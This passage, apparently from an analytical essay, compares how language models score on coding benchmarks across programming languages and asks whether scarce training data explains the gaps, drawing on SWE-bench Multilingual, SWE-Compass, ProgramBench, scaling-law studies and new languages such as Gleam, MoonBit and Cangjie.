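Test quality also differs between languages. Annotators gave the top mark for test coverage to 78% of the candidate issues in Java, 55% in C++, 49% in Go and 9% in JavaScript. They then removed issues with either of the two lowest marks, but most of the remaining JavaScript issues have only the second-best mark. Poor tests can raise a score by accepting a wrong patch, or lower it by rejecting a good one that behaves differently in some detail.

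### What a score near 100% still reveals

SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench's own multi-language version, is much smaller but draws on more projects. According to SWE-bench, it has 300 tasks from 42 repositories. Of these tasks, 43 are in Java, 42 in Go and 12 in C++, and the rest are in C, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. None are in Kotlin or Python.

Anthropic reports a score of 89.5% for Claude Opus 5, averaged over five runs. In November 2026 the company announced a stronger model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). LLM Reference's score-tracking page for this benchmark, *SWE-bench Multilingual*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6% and cites the model's system card.

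Both figures are averages over all the languages. Without separate results, the only certain facts about one language are the limits that the average imposes. Claude Opus 5 fails about 31 tasks per run and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10. The lowest possible score in a language is the one it would have if every failure were in that language:

| | Tasks | Value of one task | Lowest possible score, Opus 5 | Lowest possible score, Fable 5.2 |
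|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12 | 8.3 points | 0% | 15% |
| Go | 42 | 2.4 points | 25% | 76% |
| Java | 43 | 2.3 points | 27% | 76% |

The highest possible score is 100% in every case. Nothing suggests that either model is near the bottom of its range, but the ranges show that an average close to 100% leaves less room for a low score in any one language. Claude Fable 5.2's average rules out a very low Go score, whereas an average of 70% would have been compatible with solving no Go tasks.

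Smaller gaps between languages can remain hidden, and they may matter to users. Suppose five of Fable 5.2's ten failures were in Go. Its Go score would still be 88%, but it would fail Go tasks about six times as often as tasks in the other languages.

Even a separate C++ score would be imprecise, because the benchmark has only 12 C++ tasks. A model that resolved 11 of them would score 91.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 65% to 99%. Running the benchmark five times makes the score steadier but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few tasks.

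Claude Opus 5 scores 6.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, than on SWE-bench Multilingual. The difference is too large to be explained by chance in which issues each set includes. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers' fixes change an average of 1.3 files in each benchmark, so this comparison is fairer than the one in Multi-SWE-bench. But the Python issues come from only 12 well-known libraries and have been public for longer, so their fixes are more likely to be in a model's training data. The gap may therefore be due as much to contamination as to the languages.

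Scores from different companies are harder to compare because the test setups differ or aren't fully known. LLM Reference lists 15 models, with scores as low as 30.8%. Alibaba tested Qwen3.8-Flash, which scored 81.0%, with mini-SWE-agent, a simple public agent, while Anthropic used its own standard configuration. For many of the other models, the page doesn't list the agent.

Harder tasks would leave more room for scores to differ between languages. Claude Opus 5 scores 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, which Xu and colleagues list as covering four languages, but Anthropic again reports only the overall score. The company must have a result for every task, so it could publish scores for each language without running the benchmark again.

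### Kotlin in SWE-Compass

SWE-Compass is one of the few repository benchmarks to include Kotlin. It has 2,000 tasks in ten languages from 40 repositories, an average of only four per language. Xu and colleagues labelled 2,480 tasks from five existing benchmarks and found that all of them were bug fixes. For more variety, they added seven other types of task to SWE-Compass, such as building new features, writing tests, repairing a project's installation files and answering questions about code.

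They tested ten models with SWE-agent, and five of these again with Anthropic's Claude Code. These are some of the scores:

| Model and agent | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 26.3% | 36.9% | 52.7% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 23.5% | 34.5% | 60.0% | 18.2% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-agent | 20.8% | 30.6% | 50.0% | 16.2% | 38.1% |
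| Qwen3-Coder-480B, Claude Code | 17.7% | 21.1% | 39.4% | 13.2% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-agent | 15.9% | 26.2% | 35.9% | 15.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1, SWE-agent | 17.2% | 28.3% | 31.5% | 12.7% | 34.7% |

Python is far ahead of every other language in most Multi-SWE-bench results, but here it trails C++, Java and Kotlin in all 15 combinations of model and agent. Models' ability in Python relative to Java can't plausibly change this much between two sets of tasks, so the choice of tasks must account for a large part of at least one of these results.

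Xu and colleagues make the same point about their Python score, which they attribute partly to the difficult Python bug fixes in existing benchmarks. The mix of task types could have a similar effect. With SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 56.8% on questions about code and 16.5% on new features. If a language's tasks were 80% questions and 20% new features, the model would score 49%. With the proportions reversed, it would score 25%, even though its ability in the language was the same.

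These Kotlin scores are therefore not evidence that models are good at Kotlin, but they are still useful for comparing models in that language. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost matches Claude Sonnet 4 in Kotlin with SWE-agent, despite trailing it by 10 points in Python.

Even that comparison depends on the agent. Switching from SWE-agent to Claude Code raises Claude Sonnet 4's Kotlin score by 12 points and lowers Qwen3-Coder-480B's by 17. This may be because Anthropic developed Claude Code for its own models.

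Go is the only one of the five languages on which models score poorly in both benchmarks. In SWE-Compass, scores on Go are lower than those on C++, Java and Kotlin in all 15 combinations. If its Go tasks come mostly from different projects than those in Multi-SWE-bench, this is modest evidence that models, at least those from 2025, have a real weakness in Go. The Go tasks in both benchmarks might also be harder than the others.

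### Writing a test that reproduces a bug

*MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) evaluates whether models can use an issue description to write tests that show a bug has been fixed. At least one of the model's tests must fail on the original code and pass after the developers' fix, and none may fail after the fix.

Kusama and colleagues took the issues from Multi-SWE-bench. They first reran the developers' own tests and dropped 169 tasks where these didn't behave as expected or gave no reliable result. Of those, 119 were in Rust, half of the benchmark's Rust tasks, while only three were in Go and three in C++. The tests behind Multi-SWE-bench's Rust scores may therefore be much less reliable than those behind its Go scores, although Rust's test logs may just be harder to interpret.

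The experiments used a subset of 340 tasks. The scores are multiples of 2.5 or 2.2 points, which implies 40 or 45 tasks in each language. Here are five of the 12 combinations of model and agent:

| Model and agent | All | Python | C++ | Java | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 65.3% | 82.5% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 56.5% | 67.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 73.3% |
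| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenHands | 57.9% | 67.5% | 42.5% | 37.5% | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 51.2% | 67.5% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 37.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, SWE-agent | 31.2% | 42.5% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 17.8% | 22.2% |

In all 12 combinations, Python's rate is higher than the rate for all languages together, while the rates for Go and C++ are lower. Kusama and colleagues call this a systematic language gap and warn that Python-only tests may give overly optimistic results.

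The pattern held in all 12 combinations of model and agent, so it doesn't depend on the model or the agent. But every combination used the same 40 Python issues and the same 40 C++ issues. If the Python issues happen to be easy, they will be easy for all 12, so the result can't show whether the cause is the language or the issues.

There are good reasons to suspect the issues. The developers' own changes to the tests average 24 lines in Python and 294 in C++, the most of any language. Kusama and colleagues also point to the size of the C++ projects, which they say average 994,000 lines. That figure is doubtful, because Zan and colleagues count between 36,000 and 230,000 lines in each of the same five projects. The larger count may include data files or generated code, which a model rarely has to read.

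Python has the highest score of the eight languages in only four of the 12 combinations, and TypeScript beats it in five, including GPT-6 Astra with Codex. The TypeScript tasks here come from the same three projects as those in Multi-SWE-bench, where TypeScript was among the worst languages for fixing issues. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models here are newer and the work is different, but they suggest that the earlier low scores had little to do with any lasting difficulty in TypeScript.

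The choice of agent can again create or remove a gap between languages. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 42.5% in both Python and Java with SWE-agent, but 67.5% in Python and 35.0% in Java with Claude Code. Each score has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the exact figures are uncertain. But GPT-5.6 Luna shows a similar change. It scores 7.5 points higher in Java with SWE-agent and 22.5 points higher in Python with Codex.

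### Generating whole projects

PolyCodeEval, the benchmark in which at most 31.0% of whole repositories came out entirely right, uses 58 repositories in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++. Yang and colleagues made four kinds of task from the same repositories, so that the amount of code to write changes while the projects stay the same:

| Task | Number | What the model starts with |
|---|---|---|
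| Whole repository | 58 | A written specification |
| Whole repository with a skeleton | 58 | The specification, folders, build files and function signatures |
| One file | 150 | The rest of the repository |
| One function | 2,324 | The rest of the repository |

Each repository's original code was run through the harness before any models were tested. This check is valuable in a multi-language benchmark because if the original C++ code fails, the fault is in the harness or the tests.

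On the function tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote 48.8% of functions correctly when prompted directly. RepoCoder, a method that searches the repository for relevant code and adds it to the prompt, raised this to 71.7% without changing the model or language. If a search tool finds the right code more easily in Python than in C++, the resulting difference in scores will look like a difference in the model's ability in the two languages.

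Yang and colleagues report that the best method also changes from one language to another. For the function tasks, this is a reason to test a method in the language where a team plans to use it. For whole repositories, chance may explain some of the changes in ranking. If the 58 repositories were split evenly, each language would have about 12, so one repository would change a language's score by about 8 points, as one C++ task does in SWE-bench Multilingual.

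### Rebuilding programs in any language

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) lets the model choose which language to write in. The model gets a compiled program and its documentation, but no source code, and has to write a new program that behaves in the same way. It can run the original any number of times. The 200 original programs are mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++, with one in Java and one in Haskell. None of the nine models tested reproduced any program completely. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

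Newer models do much better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 passed 83% of the tests after one long session and 93% after five. The company left out 34 of the 200 programs because the original programs passed less than 90% of their own tests. Those tests must have been unreliable, at least on Anthropic's machines, so even a perfect copy could have lost points.

The scores don't measure skill in the original language, because a model that rebuilds a C program in Python hasn't written any C. The programs also vary widely in difficulty. ProgramBench reports that models did best on small utilities such as nnn, written in C, and fzf, written in Go. They did badly on the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, both written in C, and on the typesetting system Typst, written in Rust. An average for C therefore mostly reflects how many hard programs like FFmpeg are in the set.

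The models wrote 36% of their programs in Python, although none of the originals was in Python. For smaller tasks with no language specified, researchers found that models chose Python at least 93.5% of the time, so models seem to consider the type of software when choosing a language.

ProgramBench then repeated the test but barred models from using the language of the original, partly to stop them from reproducing memorized source code. Python's share rose to 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2 points. ProgramBench suggests that models don't reliably pick the language they would do best in, and that the rule can push a model towards a better one.

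This design's tests check only what the program does, so they work for any language. Researchers could ask each model to rebuild the same program in Python, C++, Java, Go and Kotlin and score all five versions with the same tests. This would compare languages on the same whole project, which the other repository benchmarks do not do, and would avoid translated tests and differences between repositories.

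Libraries would still give some languages an advantage. Python comes with a SQLite module, for example, so rebuilding SQLite in Python could take a few lines unless the rules forbade using that module.

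## Whether scarce training data explains the gap

Scarce training data causes weak scores, but the experiments show this mainly for languages that barely appear in the training data. For languages like Go and Kotlin, which each have tens of billions of tokens of public code, how developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as how much code exists.

### Popularity and success on LeetCode

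The weakest evidence is correlation. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, had five models solve 3,011 LeetCode problems in eight languages, with one program per problem and language. The title refers to the rich getting richer. Kotlin was not included. These are the percentages that LeetCode accepted, leaving out JavaScript:

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | Erlang | Racket |
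|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 71.2% | 24.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 50.2% | 51.8% | 1.3% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% | 55.9% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.0% | 41.7% | 45.5% | 39.2% | 24.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 37.0% | 30.2% | 32.6% | 33.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that a language's popularity determines how much training data it has, which in turn drives performance. Scores in Erlang and Racket drop far too much for chance to explain, but those two languages account for most of the average gap. DeepSeek-V3 scores 30 points lower in the four less popular languages than in the four popular ones (the paper prints 49.6, which doesn't match its own scores). Without Erlang and Racket, the difference is 4 points.

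Popularity also can't explain why the models differ so much in Go. DeepSeek-V3 loses 3 points from Python to Go and Gemini 2.5 Flash loses 18, although the same public code was available to both companies.

The prompt is a more serious problem. LeetCode calls each submitted function by a fixed name, which programmers see in the starter code. The prompt in the paper's appendix includes the problem's title and description but no starter code, so the model has to remember or guess the name. A wrong name causes a compile error in C++ and Java and a runtime error in Python and JavaScript. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 744 compile errors in C++ and 739 in Java, and 726 runtime errors in Python and 781 in JavaScript. The similarity of these counts suggests that most of the errors had the same cause, probably wrong names.

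The scores may partly measure how well a model has memorized LeetCode solutions. If so, Erlang and Racket scores would suffer most, because few people publish LeetCode solutions in those languages. The gap would still be an effect of scarce data, but the scores would be weak evidence of whether a model can write Erlang.

Gu and colleagues say they chose new problems from 2025 to limit memorisation. But Zhang and colleagues collected only 3,822 problems from the whole site, so a set of 3,011 must be mostly older ones. Erlang and Racket are also functional languages that look very different from the other six, so their low scores could come from unfamiliar design as well as scarce training data.

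Scarce training data can explain why models do better in Lua than in R if data is measured by the amount of code rather than the number of repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues found higher scores in Lua in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and benchmark, although GitHub has 517,000 Lua repositories and 981,000 in R. They suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python. But repository counts are a poor measure of the amount of code. Lua makes up 0.53% of The Stack v2 and R only 0.35%, according to *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025).

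### Training on more of a rare language

A better test is to change the training data and see whether the scores change. Orlanski and colleagues did this at Google in 2023 with models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained some models on the natural mix of 14 languages and others on a balanced mix.

The balancing method, called Unimax, gives every language an equal share of the training unless that would repeat its code more than a set number of times. The total amount of training stayed the same, so training more on Julia meant training less on Java. The seven languages with the least code were Dart, Lua, Rust, C#, R, Julia and Haskell. Go counted as high-resource, and Kotlin was not included.

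On a translated HumanEval, balancing raised scores in the low-resource languages by 66.48% and lowered them in the high-resource languages by 12.94%. These are relative changes in pass@100, so a gain of 66% would turn a score of 10% into 16.6%. They are also averages over three model sizes, with very different results:

| Relative change in pass@100 | 1 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
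| Low-resource languages | +111.9% | +68.4% | +19.2% |
| High-resource languages | −15.5% | −14.0% | −9.4% |

The larger models also trained longer, on up to 100 billion tokens compared with 20 billion for the smallest. They would have seen more Julia even in the natural mix, so it's unclear whether size or longer training made balancing less useful. Either way, the 66% figure shouldn't be applied to current models.

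Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues reasonably describe the gains as small. In the low-resource languages, the average share of tests passed rose from 5.1% with the natural mix to 9.5% when Unimax allowed no repetition. Allowing each language's code to appear twice raised it only to 10.5%. So more code in a language improves a model's ability to write it, but repeating old code helps much less than adding new code.

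### Equal data for seven languages

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 models from scratch, each on a single language. They used Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust, but not C++ or Kotlin. For each language they combined ten model sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, with six amounts of data, from 2 to 64 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula:

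$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N} + (D_c/D)^{\alpha_D}$$

$L$ is the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in code it hasn't seen. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constants $N_c$ and $D_c$ set how large the last two terms are, and the exponents $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ set how quickly they shrink as the model or the data grows. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an unlimited model size and unlimited data.

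Yang and colleagues later estimated $\alpha_D$ at 0.69 and $\alpha_N$ at 0.22 for a mix of all seven languages. With those values, doubling the data cuts the data term by 38%, while doubling the model size cuts the size term by 14%.

Python had the largest exponents, so it benefits most from more data and larger models. Rust's exponents were notably smaller. The irreducible loss was lowest in C#, followed by Java and Rust (about equal), Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues interpret this order as a ranking of how hard the languages are to learn.

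But Python is last in that ranking, even though many models get their highest pass@1 scores in it. Validation loss and pass@1 measure different things. A Java file contains many words and brackets that are easy to predict, which lowers its average loss without making the right algorithm any easier to find. Loss can be used to compare how well two models have learned Java, but not to tell whether one model writes better Java than Python.

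Another experiment in the paper comes closer to answering that. Yang and colleagues trained models on 900 billion tokens of equivalent programs in the seven languages, plus 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and measured pass@1 on MultiPL-E. These are the results for the models with 7 billion parameters:

| Arrangement of the training data | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
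| Programs in random order | 34.2% | 14.6% | 36.0% | 40.3% | 37.3% |
| Each program next to its translation | 26.2% | 32.3% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 32.9% |

Python has no lead here, which is the paper's most direct evidence that Python's usual advantage comes from having more data. The paper doesn't give each language's share of the tokens, but with equivalent programs no language should be badly short of data.

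Java's score more than doubled when each program was placed next to its translation in the training data, while Python's fell by 8 points. Both models appear to have been trained on the same programs. If so, scarcity can't explain either change. Yang and colleagues say that pairing improves code generation, but the average gain of 1.3 points comes entirely from Java. The average across the other four languages fell by 2.8 points.

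### Mixing two languages

Code in one language might make up for a shortage in another. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained one model for two passes over 64 billion tokens in a target language. They trained another for one pass over the same tokens, together with 64 billion tokens in a second language. They then compared the two models' losses in the target language.

The paper defines the gain as

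$$\Delta = \text{loss}_{\text{mixed}} - \text{loss}_{\text{repeated}}$$

where the first loss is that of the model trained on both languages, and says that a positive value is an improvement. The sign is wrong, because a better model has a lower loss, which would make Δ negative. The gains reported in the paper are the loss with repetition minus the loss with mixing. For Java mixed with C#, that is 0.903 − 0.718, or about 0.186.

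The next table gives the best and worst partner for five of the target languages, with the reduction in loss compared with repetition:

| Target language | Best partner | Worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Java, 1.4% | Rust, −2.7% |
| Java | C#, 20.6% | Python, 6.0% |
| JavaScript | Python, 5.5% | Go, 1.3% |
| C# | Python, 3.8% | Go, 1.9% |
| Go | Python, 4.8% | JavaScript, 2.7% |

Every language except Python gained from every partner. Python lost slightly with all of them except Java.

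Yang and colleagues conclude that languages with similar syntax help each other most. Their main example is Java, which benefits from added C#. But adding Java reduced the loss on C# by only 1.9%, half as much as adding Python did. Python also helped Go and JavaScript the most, although Go's syntax is more like that of Java or C#.

The Java baseline is suspicious too. Java was one of the easiest languages to predict in the single-language runs, but after repetition it had a loss of 0.903, the highest of the seven languages and well above Python's 0.753. Something seems to have gone wrong with the Java data or runs, and if it affected the repeated run most, it inflated the gain from every partner language.

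The experiment suggests that when model developers have used up the code in one language, adding code in another usually works better than training on the same code again. But no model trained on 128 billion tokens of new code in the target language, so the experiment can't show how far a second language makes up for missing data. A language with 64 billion tokens also isn't especially scarce.

### Dividing the training between languages

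Yang and colleagues extend their formula to decide how much of each language to include:

$$L(N,D;p) = A N^{-\alpha_N(p)} + B D_x^{-\alpha_D(p)} + L_\infty(p)$$

$$D_x = D_{\text{all}}\left(1+\gamma\sum_{i\ne j}p_ip_j\tau_{ij}\right)$$

Here p lists each language's share of the code, and A and B are fitted constants. The two exponents and the irreducible loss are now averages across the languages, weighted by those shares. $D_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of tokens, and $D_x$ is the effective number after accounting for how much training on one language helps with another. The coefficient $\tau_{ij}$ comes from the mixing experiment, and γ sets the weight given to this effect.

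Suppose two languages each have half the tokens, τ is 0.1 in both directions and γ is 1. The sum is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so 100 billion tokens count as 105 billion.

Yang and colleagues therefore advise giving more tokens to Python, keeping pairs such as JavaScript and TypeScript balanced, and giving fewer to languages that stop improving early, such as Rust. To test this, they trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of code each. One was trained on 50 billion tokens per language, and the other on a mix that followed the advice. The second model had a higher average pass@1 on MultiPL-E and did not score much lower in any language.

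With one model per allocation, part of the improvement could be due to chance. The formula also minimises an average loss. Its last term falls whenever tokens move from Python to C#, because C# is easier to predict, even if the model's programs are no better. A developer who wanted stable scores across languages would need a different goal, such as maximising pass@1 in the language where the model scores lowest.

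### Gleam and MoonBit

Some languages are so new that models have seen almost none of their code. Giagnorio and colleagues studied Gleam, a functional language that reached version 1 in March 2024, and MoonBit, whose compiler came out that December. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 repositories in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 21.5 million in Python.

They translated 154 HumanEval problems, 355 MBPP problems and the 227 hard McEval tasks into Gleam and MoonBit. Without help, GPT-4o solved 91% of the HumanEval problems in Python, 8% in Gleam and 13% in MoonBit. On the hard tasks, it solved 78% in Python and about 1% in each of the new languages. Some of the few successes were trivial, such as a function for the volume of a cube, which has the same body in MoonBit and Java.

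About two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in the new languages were syntax errors. In most of the established languages, including fairly rare ones such as Julia and Racket, syntax errors typically made up less than 10% of failures.

Adding code examples or documentation to the prompt helped only a little. On the hard tasks, five similar code examples raised GPT-4o's score from 1.0% to 1.2% in Gleam and from 0.9% to 8.1% in MoonBit. Passages from the official documentation raised it to 2.2% in Gleam and 6.1% in MoonBit.

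Training helped much more. Giagnorio and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

| Training | HumanEval, Gleam | HumanEval, MoonBit | Hard tasks, Gleam | Hard tasks, MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the new language | 6.5% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Functions with descriptions | 24.7% | 34.7% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| All available code and documentation | 33.0% | 41.6% | 12.5% | 25.9% |
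| The same, plus instruction transfer | 56.2% | 50.7% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The third row uses the base version of the model, which predicts text but hasn't learned to follow instructions. Training the instruction-following version directly on raw code can damage that ability. Instruction transfer avoids this by adding it afterwards:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{trained}} + (W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

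Each W is the full set of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The difference in brackets represents how the original developers changed the weights to make the model follow instructions. Adding it to the weights of the model trained on Gleam requires simple arithmetic but no further training.

Adding data in the language raised the scores, which is strong evidence that scarcity was holding the models back. The gains took only 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. Raihan and colleagues count about 4 billion for Julia, in which the same Qwen model solves 48% of the hard tasks. Even if that count is several times too high, the model reached more than half its Julia score in Gleam with a small fraction of the data, so it must have learned most of what it needed from other languages.

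The amount of training data doesn't fully explain these scores either. MoonBit had half as many training tokens as Gleam but scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. Its function signatures look like Rust's, which may have helped. Its designers also meant it to be easy for AI to write.

### Cangjie and the missing syntax

Huawei's Cangjie, released in 2024 for HarmonyOS applications, is another language with little public code. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, translated 164 HumanEval functions and 84 class-writing tasks into it by hand to make CangjieBench. They compared several ways of helping a model without training it:

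| Help given | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 15.3% | 2.0% |
| Three examples of Cangjie code | 33.9% | 23.0% | 10.9% |
| Three documentation passages | 26.2% | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| Short syntax reference | 50.4% | 40.7% | 30.2% |
| Documentation and compiler, as an agent | 66.9% | 31.9% | – |

The syntax reference is only 2,146 tokens long, but it multiplied GPT-5's score by ten. GPT-5 can't have learned to program from a few pages of text, so it must already have known how to solve the problems but lacked the Cangjie syntax to express the solutions. With the reference and ten attempts, it solved 96% of the HumanEval tasks at least once.

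The failures support this. With no help, 84% of failed programs contained syntax from another language, such as an `if` condition without the parentheses that Cangjie requires. Knowledge of familiar languages can therefore cause errors in a less familiar one. Adding a correct Python solution to the prompt with the syntax reference lowered GPT-5's HumanEval score from 64.0% to 44.5%, because fewer programs compiled.

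A separate benchmark with almost the same name, Cangjie-bench, shows how much models can differ in a language that is scarce in all their training data. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 155 translated HumanEval problems. Without help, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 3%, Qwen3-Max 8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%. Claude may have had more Cangjie in its training data or may be better at working out an unfamiliar language, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

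The same models reached 63%, 74% and 82% when they worked as agents with up to 15 turns and could search the documentation, run code and check their programs against some of the tests. Removing either documentation search or the ability to run code lowered Qwen3-Max's score by 20 points. All three models beat the 35% scored by a smaller model that Shen and colleagues had trained specifically on Cangjie.

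These gains came without any change to the training data, so a good reference and a compiler can largely make up for scarce Cangjie data, at least on short tasks. On the harder class-writing tasks, GPT-5 solved only 24% with the syntax reference and 32% as an agent.

### Reasoning training in one language

After training on public code, a model usually gets further training on exercises, much of it in Python. This could explain why a model is weak in Go even though Go has plenty of public code.

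In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on contest problems in one language, then measuring its scores in Go, PHP and Ruby. Training in Go steadily improved the model's Go scores, while training in another language barely helped on average and sometimes lowered scores. Every run started from the same model, so differences in public code can't explain this result.

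They also found a partial remedy. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 142,000 programs in eight languages, none of them Go, PHP or Ruby. They compared two versions with the same number of problems and solutions: one where every problem had solutions in all eight languages, and one where each problem appeared in only one. The first version led to better results in Go, PHP and Ruby after training in C++. Seeing the same problem solved in several languages apparently helps a model separate the algorithm from the syntax.

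This result comes from one small, older model, and larger models may transfer skills between languages more easily. Still, it is the best available explanation for why models such as Nemotron are strong in Python and very weak in Go.

Wu and colleagues point out that developers can avoid the problem in code generation by asking for Go during training. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues built their training system, Agnostics, to do this for any language, using the same kind of text input and output as Multi-LCB.

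For each of 5,369 contest problems, the model writes 32 programs in the target language. A program earns a reward of 1 if it gives the right output for every test input and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful programs more likely. If all 32 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. Adding a language takes a few lines specifying how to install it and run a program.

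These are the pass@1 scores of Qwen3-4B, with a separately trained copy for each language:

| Benchmark | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, before | 11% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Contest problems, after | 23% | 22% | 15% | 7% | 15% |
| MultiPL-E, before | 61% | 51% | 36% | – | – |
| MultiPL-E, after | 64% | 54% | 43% | – | – |

The model learned from its own programs, with no human-written Fortran added, although only 0.09% of its attempts at the training problems were correct at the start. It ended up solving more of the Fortran contest problems than Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model that solved 6%. Fine-tuning the same small model on 1,987 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score only to 3%, perhaps because many of those solutions were wrong.

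Part of the gain probably comes from learning to read input and print output correctly. That would explain why Lua and Julia scores doubled on contest problems but rose by only 3 points on MultiPL-E, where the task is to write a function. The model also appears to have learned the languages better. In OCaml, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%.

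Agnostics shows that a model can improve a lot in a rare language without more public code, but not how much of the improvement is specific to that language. To measure that, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues would have to train a copy of the model on the same problems in Python and test it in Fortran.

### Similarity and strict compilers

Similarity to a well-known language is the hardest explanation to test, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. The mixing experiment is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, since Python was the best partner for languages that don't look much like it. An older study, *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (2023), found that the best language to train on also depends on the task. For Swift, it was JavaScript for recognising equivalent programs and Kotlin for repairing code.

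Comparing Gleam with MoonBit doesn't isolate the effect of similarity either, because the two also differ in age, documentation and amount of code. A clean test would use two invented languages, one similar to Python and one not, and give a model the same small number of tokens in each.

Strict compilers produce more compile errors, but they don't necessarily cause low scores. Yang and colleagues trained models of four sizes on equivalent programs in random order, and at every size the models scored higher in TypeScript than in JavaScript, which is less strict. The type declarations in the prompt may have helped more than the extra checks hurt. Strictness alone also can't explain why models had far more compile errors in Kotlin than in Java on EvoCodeBench, since both compilers check types.

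Researchers could easily measure the effect of Go's ban on unused imports and variables by automatically removing them from the Go programs that failed to compile and running the tests again. None of these studies did so.
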